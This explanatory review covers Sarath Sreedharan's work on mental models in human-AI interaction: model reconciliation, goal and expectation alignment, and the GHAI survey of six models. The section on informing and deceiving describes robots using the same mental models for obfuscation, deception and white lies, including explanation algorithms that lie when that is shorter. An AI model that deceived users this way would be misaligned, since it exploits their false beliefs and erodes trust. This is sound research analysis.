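# Sarath Sreedharan on mental models in human-AI interaction and value alignment

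## What Sreedharan argues and the ideas behind it

Sarath Sreedharan is a computer scientist at Colorado State University who works on AI systems that plan and on the information they need about their users. He earned his doctorate at Arizona State University, according to the biography for his talk *Human-Aware AI*. While there, he wrote a series of papers with Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

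Sreedharan's work connects two problems that researchers have mostly studied separately. Explainable AI concerns machines whose decisions puzzle the people who depend on them. Value alignment concerns machines that pursue the objective someone gave them and bring about something that person did not want. Sreedharan argues that both problems start from an expectation mismatch, a difference between what the user expected the system to do or bring about and what it does. A commander who expects a robot to take the short route wants to know why it took the long one. A customer who expects a chatbot to pay the rent by credit card words the request accordingly, and the chatbot empties the checking account. For both problems, Sreedharan proposes that the system keep a model of what the person believes about it and use that model when deciding what to do.

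The alignment half of the thesis is more contentious. In *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) argued that most solutions to value alignment sideline the human or make unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with machines. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) went further in *Goal Alignment*, arguing that a user's beliefs about a machine skew any information the user gives it, so a system that takes the information at face value will misread it. In one place they call the gap between expected and actual behaviour one of the main factors behind misalignment; in another they say that the inability to model the robot correctly lies at the heart of all value alignment problems. The weaker claim is easier to defend. If "expectation" covers anything a user would have predicted, every unwelcome outcome is an expectation mismatch,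 and the stronger one is true almost by definition. The substantive claim is that people misstate what they want because they are wrong about the machine, and not only because objectives are hard to write down.

Sreedharan calls the general approach human-aware AI. The system plans with both its own model of the task and an estimate of the user's beliefs and expectations. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2020), the printed version of a presidential address, contrasts this approach with older practice, which required people to be "AI-aware" and make up for whatever the machine lacked.

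### Theory of mind and task models

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and abilities to another agent and to predict from them what that agent will do. Kambhampati points to the Sally-Anne test, in which a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's false belief from the truth. Kambhampati argues that two people who work together do something like this all the time, each using a rough model of the other's goals and capabilities, and that a machine that joins them will have to do it too.

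To do that, a program needs mental models it can compute with. Sreedharan takes his from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions before it acts. The planner starts from a task model, which contains a set of facts that can be true or false ("the cup holds tea", "the ladder stands by the cupboard"), the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end (the goal), and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the machine can perform it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. For instance, climbing a ladder might require that the ladder stands by the cupboard; afterwards "the robot is on the floor" is false and "the robot can reach the top shelf" is true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a state in which every goal fact holds. In the simple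 version that Mechergui and Sreedharan use, every action counts equally, so the best plan is the shortest.

A goal mentions only some of the facts, and the planner may leave all the others in whatever condition is easiest. This freedom causes the trouble with tea and rent described later. A task model also need not be true. The same planner can run on the task as it really is for the robot or as a user wrongly imagines it, and the plan it produces from the user's version predicts what the user expects to see. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) caution that a "model" in this sense is a way to talk about agents, not a claim about what goes on inside a human head or a machine.

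A robot that estimates what its user wants has a first-order model of the user. Learning-based alignment largely works at this level, inferring a reward or a set of preferences from a person's choices, demonstrations or ratings and training the AI on the result. A second-order model is an estimate of what the user believes about the robot, for example that it can climb ladders. In the notation that Kambhampati and Sreedharan share, M^R is the AI's own model (R for robot) and M^R_h is the human's model of the AI. The AI cannot inspect M^R_h, so it has to work with an estimate. A robot can use an estimate of the user's goals to help, or to keep out of the way when both need the same tool, but it needs the estimate of M^R_h to foresee what will surprise the user. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati conclude that explanation "cannot be a soliloquy" because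 it has to start from what the listener already believes. The 2022 paper with Zahra Zahedi expands the set of models to six.

### A cup of tea and a month's rent

The running example in Mechergui and Sreedharan is a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. The request gives the robot one goal fact, that there is tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user was hoping for good tea, but may have forgotten to mention quality or may never have considered that the robot would use anything else.

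Suppose the user also describes the steps: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves, make the tea. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. If the robot treats the description as a command, it gets stuck at the foot of the ladder, and if it ignores the description, it makes poor tea again. Mechergui and Sreedharan want the robot to simulate the plan using the user's model of the robot, in which it can climb, and look at the resulting state. In that state, the tea is made from good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. Assuming the plan would succeed in the world as the user imagines it, these facts include everything the user wants. The robot then has to find out which of them matter, asking as few questions as possible, and look for its own way to bring them about.

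Mechergui and Sreedharan think the simpler approach of asking users outright whether tea is really all they need is bound to fail, because people leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks for tea, for example, wouldn't think to add that it should contain water.

The example is slightly flawed as support for the thesis, because a user who knew the robot perfectly could still forget to mention quality. The false belief about the ladder is a separate problem, since it makes the user's instructions misleading to any machine that lacks a model of that belief. A clearer example would be a user who doesn't mention quality because they are sure the robot can reach the good leaves.

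In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) apply the argument to language models, using an example with a similar mixture of causes. A customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot picks the optimal plan and pays at once from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees that the customer cannot cover. The customer may have assumed that the chatbot knew about the card, or may have forgotten to mention it. In the better version, the chatbot treats the request as possibly incomplete and asks the customer what plan they expected it to follow. The answer supplies the missing part of the goal, and perhaps also a fact that the chatbot lacked, such as a new due date. A chatbot with only a first-order model would have little reason to ask, since the answer concerns what the customer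 believes about the chatbot.

### Explanation and its inverse

Human-aware AI began as an account of explanation, and the alignment work is easiest to understand alongside that account. Kambhampati illustrates the account with a search-and-rescue robot working at a disaster site under a remote commander. Both start with the same map. The robot discovers that debris blocks the shortest path, so M^R now differs from M^R_h, and the commander still expects the robot to take that path.

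The robot can clear the debris and go the expected way. This is explicable behaviour, in which the robot looks for a plan that balances efficiency in its own model against distance from the plan the commander would predict. Such a plan can be inefficient, and sometimes none is possible. The robot may instead take the detour, which is the best route on the corrected map, and tell the commander about the debris. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, treats such explanations as a way to repair a difference between two models. The robot could send all of M^R, but that would take a lot of communication and be hard for anyone to take in. So it searches for a minimal set of corrections, ε, such that its plan is what a person with the model M^R_h + ε would expect. Here one fact about one path is enough. Kambhampati also allows compromises, in which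 the robot accepts a less efficient route and explains only what remains surprising about it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe alignment as the reverse of this process. A robot that explains itself keeps its plan and changes the user's expectations, correcting their model until the plan no longer surprises them. A robot trying to align itself uses the user's model as evidence instead of correcting it. It infers from the instructions what outcome the user had in mind, then changes its own plan to produce that outcome.

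Goal alignment differs from explicable behaviour, though the two are closely related. Explicable planning usually starts from a known goal and shapes the robot's behaviour to match what an observer would expect. Goal alignment starts from a goal that the robot knows only in part, and it is concerned with results, which the robot may achieve in a way that looks nothing like what the user pictured. A robot that used a broom handle to hook down the tin of good leaves would satisfy the tea drinker but confuse anyone watching.

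The distinction is less clear when people care how a thing gets done. Mechergui and Sreedharan's technical answer is that a planner can rewrite a condition on how events unfold as a fact about the final state. The goal can then include both "the leaves are good" and "the robot never stood on the worktop". The robot still has to discover that the user minds it standing there.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024), by Mechergui and Sreedharan, extends the idea to reward functions. The robot's objective is to satisfy the user's expectations where it can and to recognise when no available plan will satisfy them. In that case the robot has to explain itself to the user, which is the same problem that the commander posed.

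### Three asymmetries

Sreedharan attributes expectation mismatch to three asymmetries between a system and its user: knowledge, inferential ability and vocabulary. The classification goes back to his dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, and he repeated it in a conference abstract with the same title as his talk, Sreedharan (2023), *Human-Aware AI*.

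The ladder and the debris both involve asymmetries of knowledge, where one party knows a fact that the other doesn't. The two parties can also differ in inferential ability, even when they know the same facts. A customer might know exactly how the chatbot works and what is in the account, and still fail to foresee that the quickest way to pay the rent leads to an overdraft. Tulli and colleagues add that a model of what the human expects has to include the reasoning ability the human thinks the system has, which may be more or less than its actual ability. Differences in vocabulary concern the terms each party uses to represent the task. If a cook sorts tea into good and bad, but a robot's model contains only shelf positions and weights, the cook's goal cannot be expressed in the robot's terms.

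Researchers have studied these very unequally. Tulli and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on sequential decision-making from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found that the overwhelming majority modelled what the human knows. A few modelled how people reason, and the fewest modelled vocabulary. Sreedharan's own alignment papers show a similar imbalance. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user and the robot describe the world with the same set of facts, though they think existing methods can easily relax this assumption. Sikes and Sreedharan assume this too, along with access to the human's model. The second assumption is a strong one, because a working system would have to get the model from somewhere, and a wrong estimate of the user's beliefs could lead it to pursue the wrong outcome.

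Sreedharan compares human-AI interaction to the double empathy problem, a theory from autism research that Damian Milton proposed in 2012 to explain the difficulty autistic people have in social interaction. Milton argues that a core reason for the difficulty is that autistic and non-autistic people communicate and think differently, so each group misunderstands the other. Sreedharan sees the same pattern between users and AI systems, which are highly capable but remain hard to explain and control. He thinks it is more pronounced there because users may have to work with an intelligence that is truly alien to them.

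The comparison is useful because it does not blame the user for the confusion. However, evidence about autistic and non-autistic people does not transfer to machines, and the comparison fits Sreedharan's remedies less well. When two groups of people misunderstand each other, either can learn to read the other better. Sreedharan instead places most of the work on the system by asking it to be aware of the asymmetries.

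### Everyday failures and catastrophic ones

Sreedharan and Kambhampati note that many people regard value alignment as one of the central safety problems in AI, and Mechergui and Sreedharan observe that researchers usually study it through scenarios in which misalignment could be catastrophic. Sreedharan uses domestic examples instead, partly on the view that richer settings hide the basic cause of misalignment. *Goal Alignment* reduces the problem to a robot with a simple goal and actions that always have the same effects, and Mechergui and Sreedharan hold that everything they find there is equally present in more complex settings. Sikes and Sreedharan describe a scale of outcomes, from mismatches that merely frustrate users to those with side effects that threaten them, and connect the threatening cases with AI safety research.

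So the small examples rest on the claim that a mistake over tea has the same form as a mistake with much more at stake. That may well be right about how the mistake arises, but recovering from it can be much harder when the stakes are high. Someone who gets bad tea can send it back and explain, and the robot learns something about what they expected. A method that relies on questions and corrections is less useful when the first error leaves no chance to correct it.

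Mechergui and Sreedharan also set aside which values a machine ought to have. Their framework leaves open what goals a user may specify, so a robot that was perfectly aligned in their sense would serve a bad purpose as faithfully as a good one. A good model of the user's beliefs also does not guarantee that the machine will treat the user well. Sreedharan, Anagha Kulkarni and Kambhampati acknowledge this about their own methods in the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2022), which is mainly about cooperation but also covers using the same mental models for obfuscation and deception. A machine that can estimate what a person wrongly believes about it can correct the belief, plan around it, or deliberately leave it in place.

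## The 2022 paper: six models and the research they classify

The framework described so far has a machine that acts and a person who watches it. Much of the research on people and AI doesn't fit that arrangement, because people also teach machines, take their advice and work beside them. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, extended the framework to these cases and named the result generalized human-aware interaction (GHAI). The first author, Zahra Zahedi, and both coauthors were at Arizona State University when they did the work, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv in February 2022. A workshop version with the same title and tables (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) followed at the next year's AAAI conference.

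The paper is meant to organize a scattered literature. Its examples come from robotics, planning, crowdsourcing and machine learning, and it makes no argument about AI safety. It is indirectly relevant to alignment because it provides a vocabulary for describing who believes what about whom, and a rough overview of which beliefs researchers have built systems around.

*Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, had already classified much of the same literature along four dimensions: who helps whom, what kind of task and model is involved, which party knows more, and what the team is for. It considered mental models mainly where an AI helps a person who has to make sense of its behaviour, whereas the 2022 paper bases its whole classification on them. For example, the 2021 survey lists RADAR, a system that helps a human planner put a plan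 together, as two-way help on a sequential task in which the AI knows more. The 2022 entries record which beliefs change: RADAR gives the planner facts about the task that the planner lacked, and the planner's criticisms refine RADAR's model of the planner. The 2022 classification is more useful to anyone who wants to build or test such a system, because it specifies what the system has to represent.

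### The models, with an example

A task model in GHAI is any mathematical model that covers objectives, the state of the world and how the world changes. It can be a planning model of the kind described earlier or a set of differential equations, as long as someone can derive decisions from it. In the notation, the superscript identifies the party that the model describes, and the subscript identifies the party that holds it. The subscript is omitted when the two are the same.

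Suppose a caretaker and a robot have to move boxes from a school basement to the third floor. The lift broke down this morning. The robot knows this, but the caretaker doesn't. Neither knows that an engineer has just repaired it.

| Model | Who holds it, and what it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| M* | Nobody; the true joint task | The lift works again |
| M^R | The robot, about itself | It can climb stairs |
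| M^H | The caretaker, about herself | She can take the lift |
| M^R_h | The caretaker, about the robot | It cannot climb stairs |
| M^H_r | The robot, about how the caretaker sees herself | She thinks she can take the lift |
| M*_r | The robot, about the whole job | The lift is broken, so she will have to use the stairs |
| M*_h | The caretaker, about the whole job | The lift works, and the robot needs it to get upstairs |

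The table has seven rows, although Zahedi and colleagues refer to six models. The count is six if M* is left out, which would make sense because neither party has access to it.

The least obvious distinction is between M^H_r, the robot's record of what the caretaker thinks she can do, and the part of M*_r that covers what the robot thinks she can really do. The robot needs both to detect a mistake that it could correct. With only the first, it would correctly predict that she will walk to the lift, but it would have no reason to warn her. With only the second, it would wrongly expect her to take the stairs.

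But the correction would come from M*_r, which is out of date here. If the robot tells the caretaker that the lift is broken, it replaces her true belief with its own false one. Model communication in GHAI moves one party's beliefs towards the other's, which may not be closer to the truth.

### Communicating and following

Zahedi and colleagues sort behaviour into two broad kinds, and a system can do both. In model communication, one party uses its beliefs about the task to change the other's beliefs. In model following, a party takes the other's beliefs into account when it chooses what to do.

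Communication can start from either side and can be explicit or implicit. RADAR communicates explicitly when it gives the planner new facts. A robot arm communicates implicitly through what roboticists call legible motion, moving so that an onlooker can infer early which object it is reaching for. A human teacher can explicitly tell a learning program which action to take next, or teach it implicitly by demonstrating the task. In one system in the survey, the robot gives nonverbal feedback that corrects the teacher's idea of the robot (M^R_h), so that the teacher can choose more helpful demonstrations.

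Model following also has two forms. In one, multi-model alignment, a party looks for a decision that is valid under one model and valid, or even close to the best, under another. Examples include explicable behaviour and a system that writes instructions for people with limited senses. The system looks for the best policy a person could carry out, even when they cannot tell some situations apart. "Alignment" here means agreement between models, not value alignment.

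In response-seeking behaviour, one party uses its model of the other to draw out a particular response. The clearest case is a program that uses its current model of a person to choose questions whose answers will improve that model. Zahedi and colleagues also include a factory robot that predicts a worker's movements and plans a safe path around them. This example fits the definition less well, since the robot is trying to avoid the worker rather than get a response.

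### What the tables contain

The first of the paper's three tables covers information that comes from the AI. It lists 30 works, of which 25 update the user's model of the AI (M^R_h) and seven update the user's model of themselves (M^H), with two doing both. Only nine use M^H_r to decide what to convey. The largest group, 20 works, updates only M^R_h and doesn't use M^H_r.

The second table covers information that starts with the human. It has 18 entries for 17 works, because one appears twice. Twelve of the works use the information to improve the AI's own model, seven use it to refine the AI's model of the person, and two of these do both. In only five works, the person draws on a model of the AI when deciding what to tell it. The third table lists 13 works on model following, ten under multi-model alignment and three under response-seeking. In seven of the ten, the AI fits its decisions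 to M^R_h.

These numbers are approximate because the paper's text and table are inconsistent in places. According to the text, every work that updates M^H also uses M^H_r, but one in the table does not. The table also lists the group's own textbook where the text discusses a paper on explanations in the user's vocabulary.

A larger problem is that most of the works come from a few connected groups. Of the 51 different works in the three tables, Kambhampati is a co-author of 24, and Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, is an author of another 14. Zahedi and colleagues do not describe a search procedure. The tables cover the work of these groups well, but they are a poor basis for judging what the field as a whole does or neglects.

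The gaps Zahedi and colleagues point out should be read with that in mind, though several are convincing on their own merits. Most of the systems send information one way, in a single exchange. The main exceptions are the robot that gives its teacher feedback, and RADAR and related systems, in which the person makes the final decision and can reject an explanation or ask for another. Even these exchanges end once the parties settle one decision. Zahedi and colleagues found no system that supports a working relationship over many tasks, where earlier interactions affect later ones.

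Long relationships depend on trust, which the six models leave out. Many of the surveyed systems assume that a person who learns what the AI believes will come to believe it too. But a caretaker who distrusts the robot may hear that the lift is broken and conclude that the robot has misunderstood the job. One who trusts it too much will climb three flights of stairs when the robot wrongly reports that the lift is broken.

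Most of the works also treat disagreement as a difference in knowledge and ignore differences in reasoning ability. Zahedi and colleagues say that attempts to account for differences in reasoning are mostly at an early stage. Some researchers simplify the information or the decision so that people can follow it, and others train a stand-in model to predict how people will react.

The last gap concerns people who adapt their behavior to the AI's model of them. For example, a driver who suspects that a self-driving car has not detected that she is giving way might brake early and obviously to make it clear. None of the surveyed works covers a person comparing M^H with M^H_r in this way.

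### A level of belief that the notation leaves out

To behave like that, the driver needs a belief about what the car believes about her, and GHAI has no symbol for such a belief. Zahedi and colleagues leave out further nesting, arguing that people seldom reason through many levels and that most existing systems avoid it. That is a reasonable argument against a fourth or fifth level, but it doesn't work against the next level up, which human-aware systems already use.

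A robot that adapts to M^R_h or tries to correct it has only an estimate of it to work from, and that estimate is a second-order model. Two earlier works by the same group, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* and Kambhampati, give the estimate its own symbol, M^R_h with a tilde over the M, but GHAI does not use the tilde.

The notation therefore cannot describe a robot that is wrong about what its user thinks of it. For example, if the caretaker saw the robot on the stairs yesterday and the robot is unaware of this, it may explain what she already knows or plan as if she didn't know it. The omission also distorts the first table, whose columns record whether a system uses M^H_r but not whether it uses an estimate of M^R_h. Model reconciliation depends entirely on such an estimate, yet it appears among the 20 works with no mark for using a model of the user. Sreedharan's alignment work needs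 this estimate more than any other, because it infers what users want partly from what they believe about the machine.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) stated the limits of their account more explicitly in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. They assumed that the person does not expect the machine to model her, so she never reads its behaviour as a message meant for her. They acknowledged that this assumption can fail. Someone who knows that a robot is trying to communicate may accept an odd detour as a signal, and modelling that person requires another level of nesting.

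### Informing and deceiving

The same group of 20 works includes both legible motion and systems that hide a robot's goals. One hides them from an adversary, and another hides them from enemies while making them clear to friends. All count as implicit communication that updates M^R_h. The classification records which belief changed, but not whether it became more accurate.

Sreedharan and colleagues show that legible and deceptive behaviour are mathematically similar. Let τ be the behaviour an observer has seen so far, and P(M^R | τ) the probability that the observer then gives to the robot's true model. In the simplest case, legible behaviour makes this probability high and deceptive behaviour makes it low. Obfuscation spreads the observer's belief across many possible models, which amounts to maximising the entropy of that belief. The same planner can produce any of these behaviours if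 given a different objective, and the observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether it is leading to a true conclusion.

Model following has a similar problem. A robot that stays in the basement because the caretaker thinks it can't climb stairs behaves explicably but also confirms her mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that one could call this a white lie. If the robot chooses only among plans that were already optimal for it, they regard its behaviour as a lie by omission.

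In principle, an AI could use model reconciliation to bring M^R_h closer to a false model instead of M^R. Kambhampati treats this as one of the "ethical quandaries" of giving machines mental models, since people's ability to lie also depends largely on modeling what others think. His example is a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. He leaves open whether and when that would be acceptable.

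Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) had already put this question to 147 online participants in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asking them to imagine a search-and-rescue operation after an earthquake. One group had a human teammate, one had a robot teammate, and one judged a robot's conduct towards a human. In one scenario, a teammate asks about a roundabout route. An honest answer has to list several piles of rubble, but one false statement, that a certain door is blocked, would explain the route just as well. Participants rated how acceptable the lie was.

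Opinion was split across the scenarios, with most people clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. People were more accepting when a robot was misled, and about 60 per cent of those asked about that case approved of the white lie. When a human was misled, it made little difference overall whether a person or a robot told the lie. The study measured attitudes to an imaginary case, so it can't show how people would react if they found out a machine had really lied to them.

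The same paper makes a technical point that matters more for alignment. Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that their explanation algorithm normally makes only statements consistent with the robot's own model. Without that restriction, it can produce white lies whenever they are shorter or easier to follow. This can happen without malice and even when the robot understands the team's goal, so getting the goal right would not prevent the lie. GHAI has symbols for both the AI's model and the user's belief about it, so it could record the difference between them. A further column could show whether a system narrows or widens that difference, but Zahedi and colleagues did not include one.

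### A more systematic count

The 2024 review by Tulli and colleagues uses only two of the models, M^H and M^R_h, but it explains how they chose their papers. They searched Semantic Scholar with terms that included "human", "aware", "theory of mind" and "plan", and found 312 papers. They narrowed these to 66 by reading the titles, abstracts and texts, then to 46 by keeping only papers that at least two authors judged relevant.

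The method is repeatable but rather imprecise. Tulli and colleagues discuss a paper on detecting objects in architects' floor plans, which was presumably included because of the word "plan". They warn that four conferences over a few years make a narrow sample, and that robotics venues would probably have included more cases of people as supervisors and teammates.

The review by Tulli and colleagues found a clear lack of work on M^R_h, yet 25 of the 30 works in the 2022 paper's first GHAI table update that model. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the table includes only systems that convey information to people. Still, the difference most likely comes from how the works were selected. Researchers who start from human-aware AI will find plenty of work on what users believe about machines, while a keyword search of the big conferences finds little. The review is therefore better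 evidence than the 2022 paper for Sreedharan's complaint that the field neglects the subject.

Neither survey can show that the neglect does any harm. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that fitting so many works into one scheme highlights how central mental models are to human-AI interaction, but they define a model so broadly that almost any system that makes decisions would fit. Tulli and colleagues count a system as human-aware even if its designer considered modelling the user and decided against it. When a scheme can accommodate nearly everything, a good fit is weak evidence that the scheme is right. An empty cell is more informative, though the problem may be unimportant or very hard rather than overlooked. To find out whether modelling a user's beliefs helps a machine serve that user better, someone has to build one machine with the model and one without and compare them.

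Tulli and colleagues consider studies with human subjects the most reliable test of whether a human-aware system works, and they cite eight of the 46 papers for including one. They also cite eleven papers for drawing on the social sciences.

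## The formal argument: how a wrong belief about an AI produces a wrong objective

The formal papers behind Sreedharan's view of alignment use simulated users instead of human subjects. They build on a 2022 position paper by Sreedharan and Kambhampati, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. That paper criticizes existing alignment methods, and the later papers apply its criticism mainly to three of them.

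In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot infers the reward from what the person does and acts to increase it. In inverse reward design, from 2017, a designer writes a reward function, and the robot treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. In learning from human preferences, people compare or rate samples of behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their judgements, and the AI trains on the result.

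All three methods allow for people being bad at writing down what they want, but Mechergui and Sreedharan object that none of them models what the person believes about the robot.

### Between the stated goal and the expected result

Goal alignment uses the simple planning model described earlier, in which a goal is a set of facts. Let G be the user's stated goal and G* the user's real goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan call G misaligned if the robot has at least one plan that achieves G but not G*. "There is tea" is misaligned because the robot can make tea from poor leaves.

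This definition does not mention beliefs, so it also covers a user who forgets to ask for good leaves. In a 2023 article for *AI Magazine*, Sreedharan gives a version of the tea example without that ambiguity. The good tea bags are on a shelf beside the robot and the poor ones are in the next room, so the user sees no need to say which to use, but the robot cannot reach the shelf.

The user's beliefs enter the formal account through the plan that the user supplies. Let F be the set of facts that would hold at the end if the plan worked as the user imagines. Then

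G ⊆ G* ⊆ F.

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the true goal contains everything the user stated and nothing outside the result the user expected. This rules out users who ask for something they don't want, as well as users whose plan would disappoint them even if it went as they imagined. That is a strong restriction, since Mechergui and Sreedharan themselves list faulty reasoning among the causes of misalignment.

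In the ladder example, suppose the user states only "tea made", and F adds "good leaves" and "ladder used". Four goals are then possible. Suppose also that the robot can't climb but can hook down the good leaves with a broom handle.

| Possible true goal | Can the robot achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Tea made | Yes |
| Tea made, good leaves | Yes |
| Tea made, ladder used | No |
| Tea made, good leaves, ladder used | No |

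The robot can find out whether it can satisfy the user by asking about the ladder, but not by asking about the leaves. If the user doesn't care about the ladder, the robot makes tea with good leaves. That satisfies both remaining goals, so the robot doesn't need to know whether the leaves mattered. If the user does care about the ladder, no plan will work, and the robot can report that.

The actual algorithm asks more questions. On the paper's version of the example, which includes more facts, it asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs and at most eight. It ranks questions by an approximate score, so it presumably does not always ask about the ladder first.

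Part of that score is an estimate of how likely the user is to want each fact to be true. Making tea doesn't in itself require fetching a ladder, so a fact that explains the extra steps is more likely to belong to the goal. Let C be the number of steps in the user's plan, and C_f the fewest steps that would achieve both the stated goal and fact f in the user's model. The probability that f belongs to the goal is proportional to e^(−β|C − C_f|), where β reflects how reliably the user chooses short plans. The user's tea plan has five steps. If making tea with good leaves takes all five, the fact that the leaves are good gets a weight of 1. If making tea and having the ladder by the cupboard takes only four, the fact that the ladder is there gets a weight of about 0.37 when β is 1.

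Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the robot can satisfy the user within a given number of questions. Nobody has an efficient general method for problems this hard. For the proof, they take an ordinary planning problem and add a user who believes in a magic action that achieves the goal in one step. The user's plan is just that action, so it doesn't help the robot, which still has to solve the original problem. Planning is already this hard when the robot knows the whole goal, so the proof doesn't show that false beliefs add any difficulty.

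Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from a planning competition, five from each of five domains. They removed one fact from each problem's goal to get the stated goal. To get the user's model, they randomly deleted some of the preconditions of actions and some of the facts that actions make false. The algorithm needed no questions in 13 problems, because the robot could bring about everything in F. In eight of the other 12, including all five block-stacking problems, it asked more than 80 per cent of the available questions. It asked the most questions on a problem about a rover, an average of 29.3 out of a possible 55.

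The deletions only make actions look easier, or their downsides smaller, than they are, so the simulated users always overestimate the robot. The baseline robot asks about every unstated fact in F, which also requires the user's model, so the experiment measures how well the algorithm uses that model. It doesn't show how much worse a robot without the model would do.

Asking no questions also has a drawback, because F includes things that the user merely puts up with. Suppose the user expects a dirty saucepan because they think the robot can't use a kettle. If the robot can achieve everything in F, the algorithm returns a plan that does so, and the robot dirties a saucepan for no reason. In his 2023 article, Sreedharan describes a better arrangement, where the robot tells the user about an opportunity they have overlooked and takes it only if they change their expectations. He calls techniques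 for such exchanges an open challenge.

### Two switches and no correct reward

*Expectation Alignment* extends the argument to tasks that involve chance and rewards. It uses a Markov decision process, in which each action an agent takes leads to new states with certain probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy specifies what to do in every state. An optimal policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

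The expectation set is a list of limits on how often the robot should be in particular states. "Never enter the flooded room" sets the frequency for that room to zero, and "reach the exit" requires a frequency above zero for the exit. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that these limits can represent what people expect, not that people think in such numbers.

A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the user thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the user's model. A human-sufficient reward looks right to the user who wrote it, but it is misspecified if at least one policy that is actually optimal for the robot breaks an expectation.

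Theorem 1 states that in some cases every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The proof uses a robot with two switches. Switch A leads to a safe end state and switch B to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. She wants the robot to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one. The robot does nothing after pressing a switch, so she can set only two rewards, r_A for pressing A and r_B for pressing B.

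1. The supervisor thinks B is safe. She will accept a reward function only if she expects it to make the robot press B, which requires r_B to be at least as high as r_A.
2. Pressing B is then optimal in reality too, and it takes the robot to the unsafe state. The reward is misspecified.
3. The robot would be sure to reach safety only if r_A were higher than r_B. But the supervisor would reject that reward, because in her model it sends the robot to the unsafe state.

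No reward is right in both models, so no method can find the supervisor's one "true" reward. Her expectation is the same in both, because she wants the robot in the safe state whichever switch leads there.

The example depends on rewarding actions. If the supervisor could reward the robot for being in the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. She would expect the robot to press B, and it would reach the safe state by pressing A instead. The theorem would still hold, because it can also be proved with a robot that cannot reach the safe state, but that case is no argument against the idea of a true reward. *Expectation Alignment* goes too far in concluding that the theorem rules out inverse reward design, since a designer can often reward outcomes, and the paper's own experiments attach rewards only to states.

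The paper also gives a method for recovering the user's expectations. The method assumes that the user expects an optimal policy and wants the robot to visit some states and avoid others. If even one policy that is optimal in the user's model passes through a state, the user can't have meant to forbid that state, and if even one skips it, the user can't have required it. The algorithm checks each state with linear programming, a standard way to maximise a quantity under linear constraints, and produces one list of states that may be forbidden and another of states that may be required.

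A further linear program searches the robot's real model for a policy that respects both lists, with a penalty for each violation. If no policy fully respects both lists, the robot uses the violations to decide what to ask, for example "do I need to avoid this square?" It then updates the lists and tries again until it finds an acceptable policy or establishes that none exists.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world, the largest 12 squares by 12, with five random versions of each at four sizes. The simulated user's map was slightly wrong. In one world, the user did not know about a moving walkway. The method used an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes even on the slowest one. An earlier method, minimax-regret querying, failed to solve any problem within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design finished in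 under a second but broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the step in which inverse reward design infers a range of possible rewards and gave it their own two lists instead. Inverse reward design also couldn't ask questions, while their method received correct answers to all of its questions. Both methods used lists that came from the user's model, so the result shows the value of asking questions but doesn't isolate the value of modelling the user.

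### Things that go without saying

Both papers assume that the robot knows the user's model exactly. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, including Sreedharan, 2025) relaxes this assumption by giving the robot a set of models the user might have.

In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She may want to see the river and the centre, but has no reason to mention them because she thinks every route includes them. If an assistant sends her by metro, she gets to the museum but misses the sights she was looking forward to.

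Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. They assume that the user's unstated goals are all bottlenecks in the user's own model. To test a state, the algorithm puts a large penalty on it and a small reward on the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The algorithm pools the bottlenecks from all possible user models, finds which of them the robot can visit on one journey, and plans its questions to keep the expected number of questions low. It starts with questions about states the robot can't reach, because a single "yes" to one of these shows that no plan will satisfy the user.

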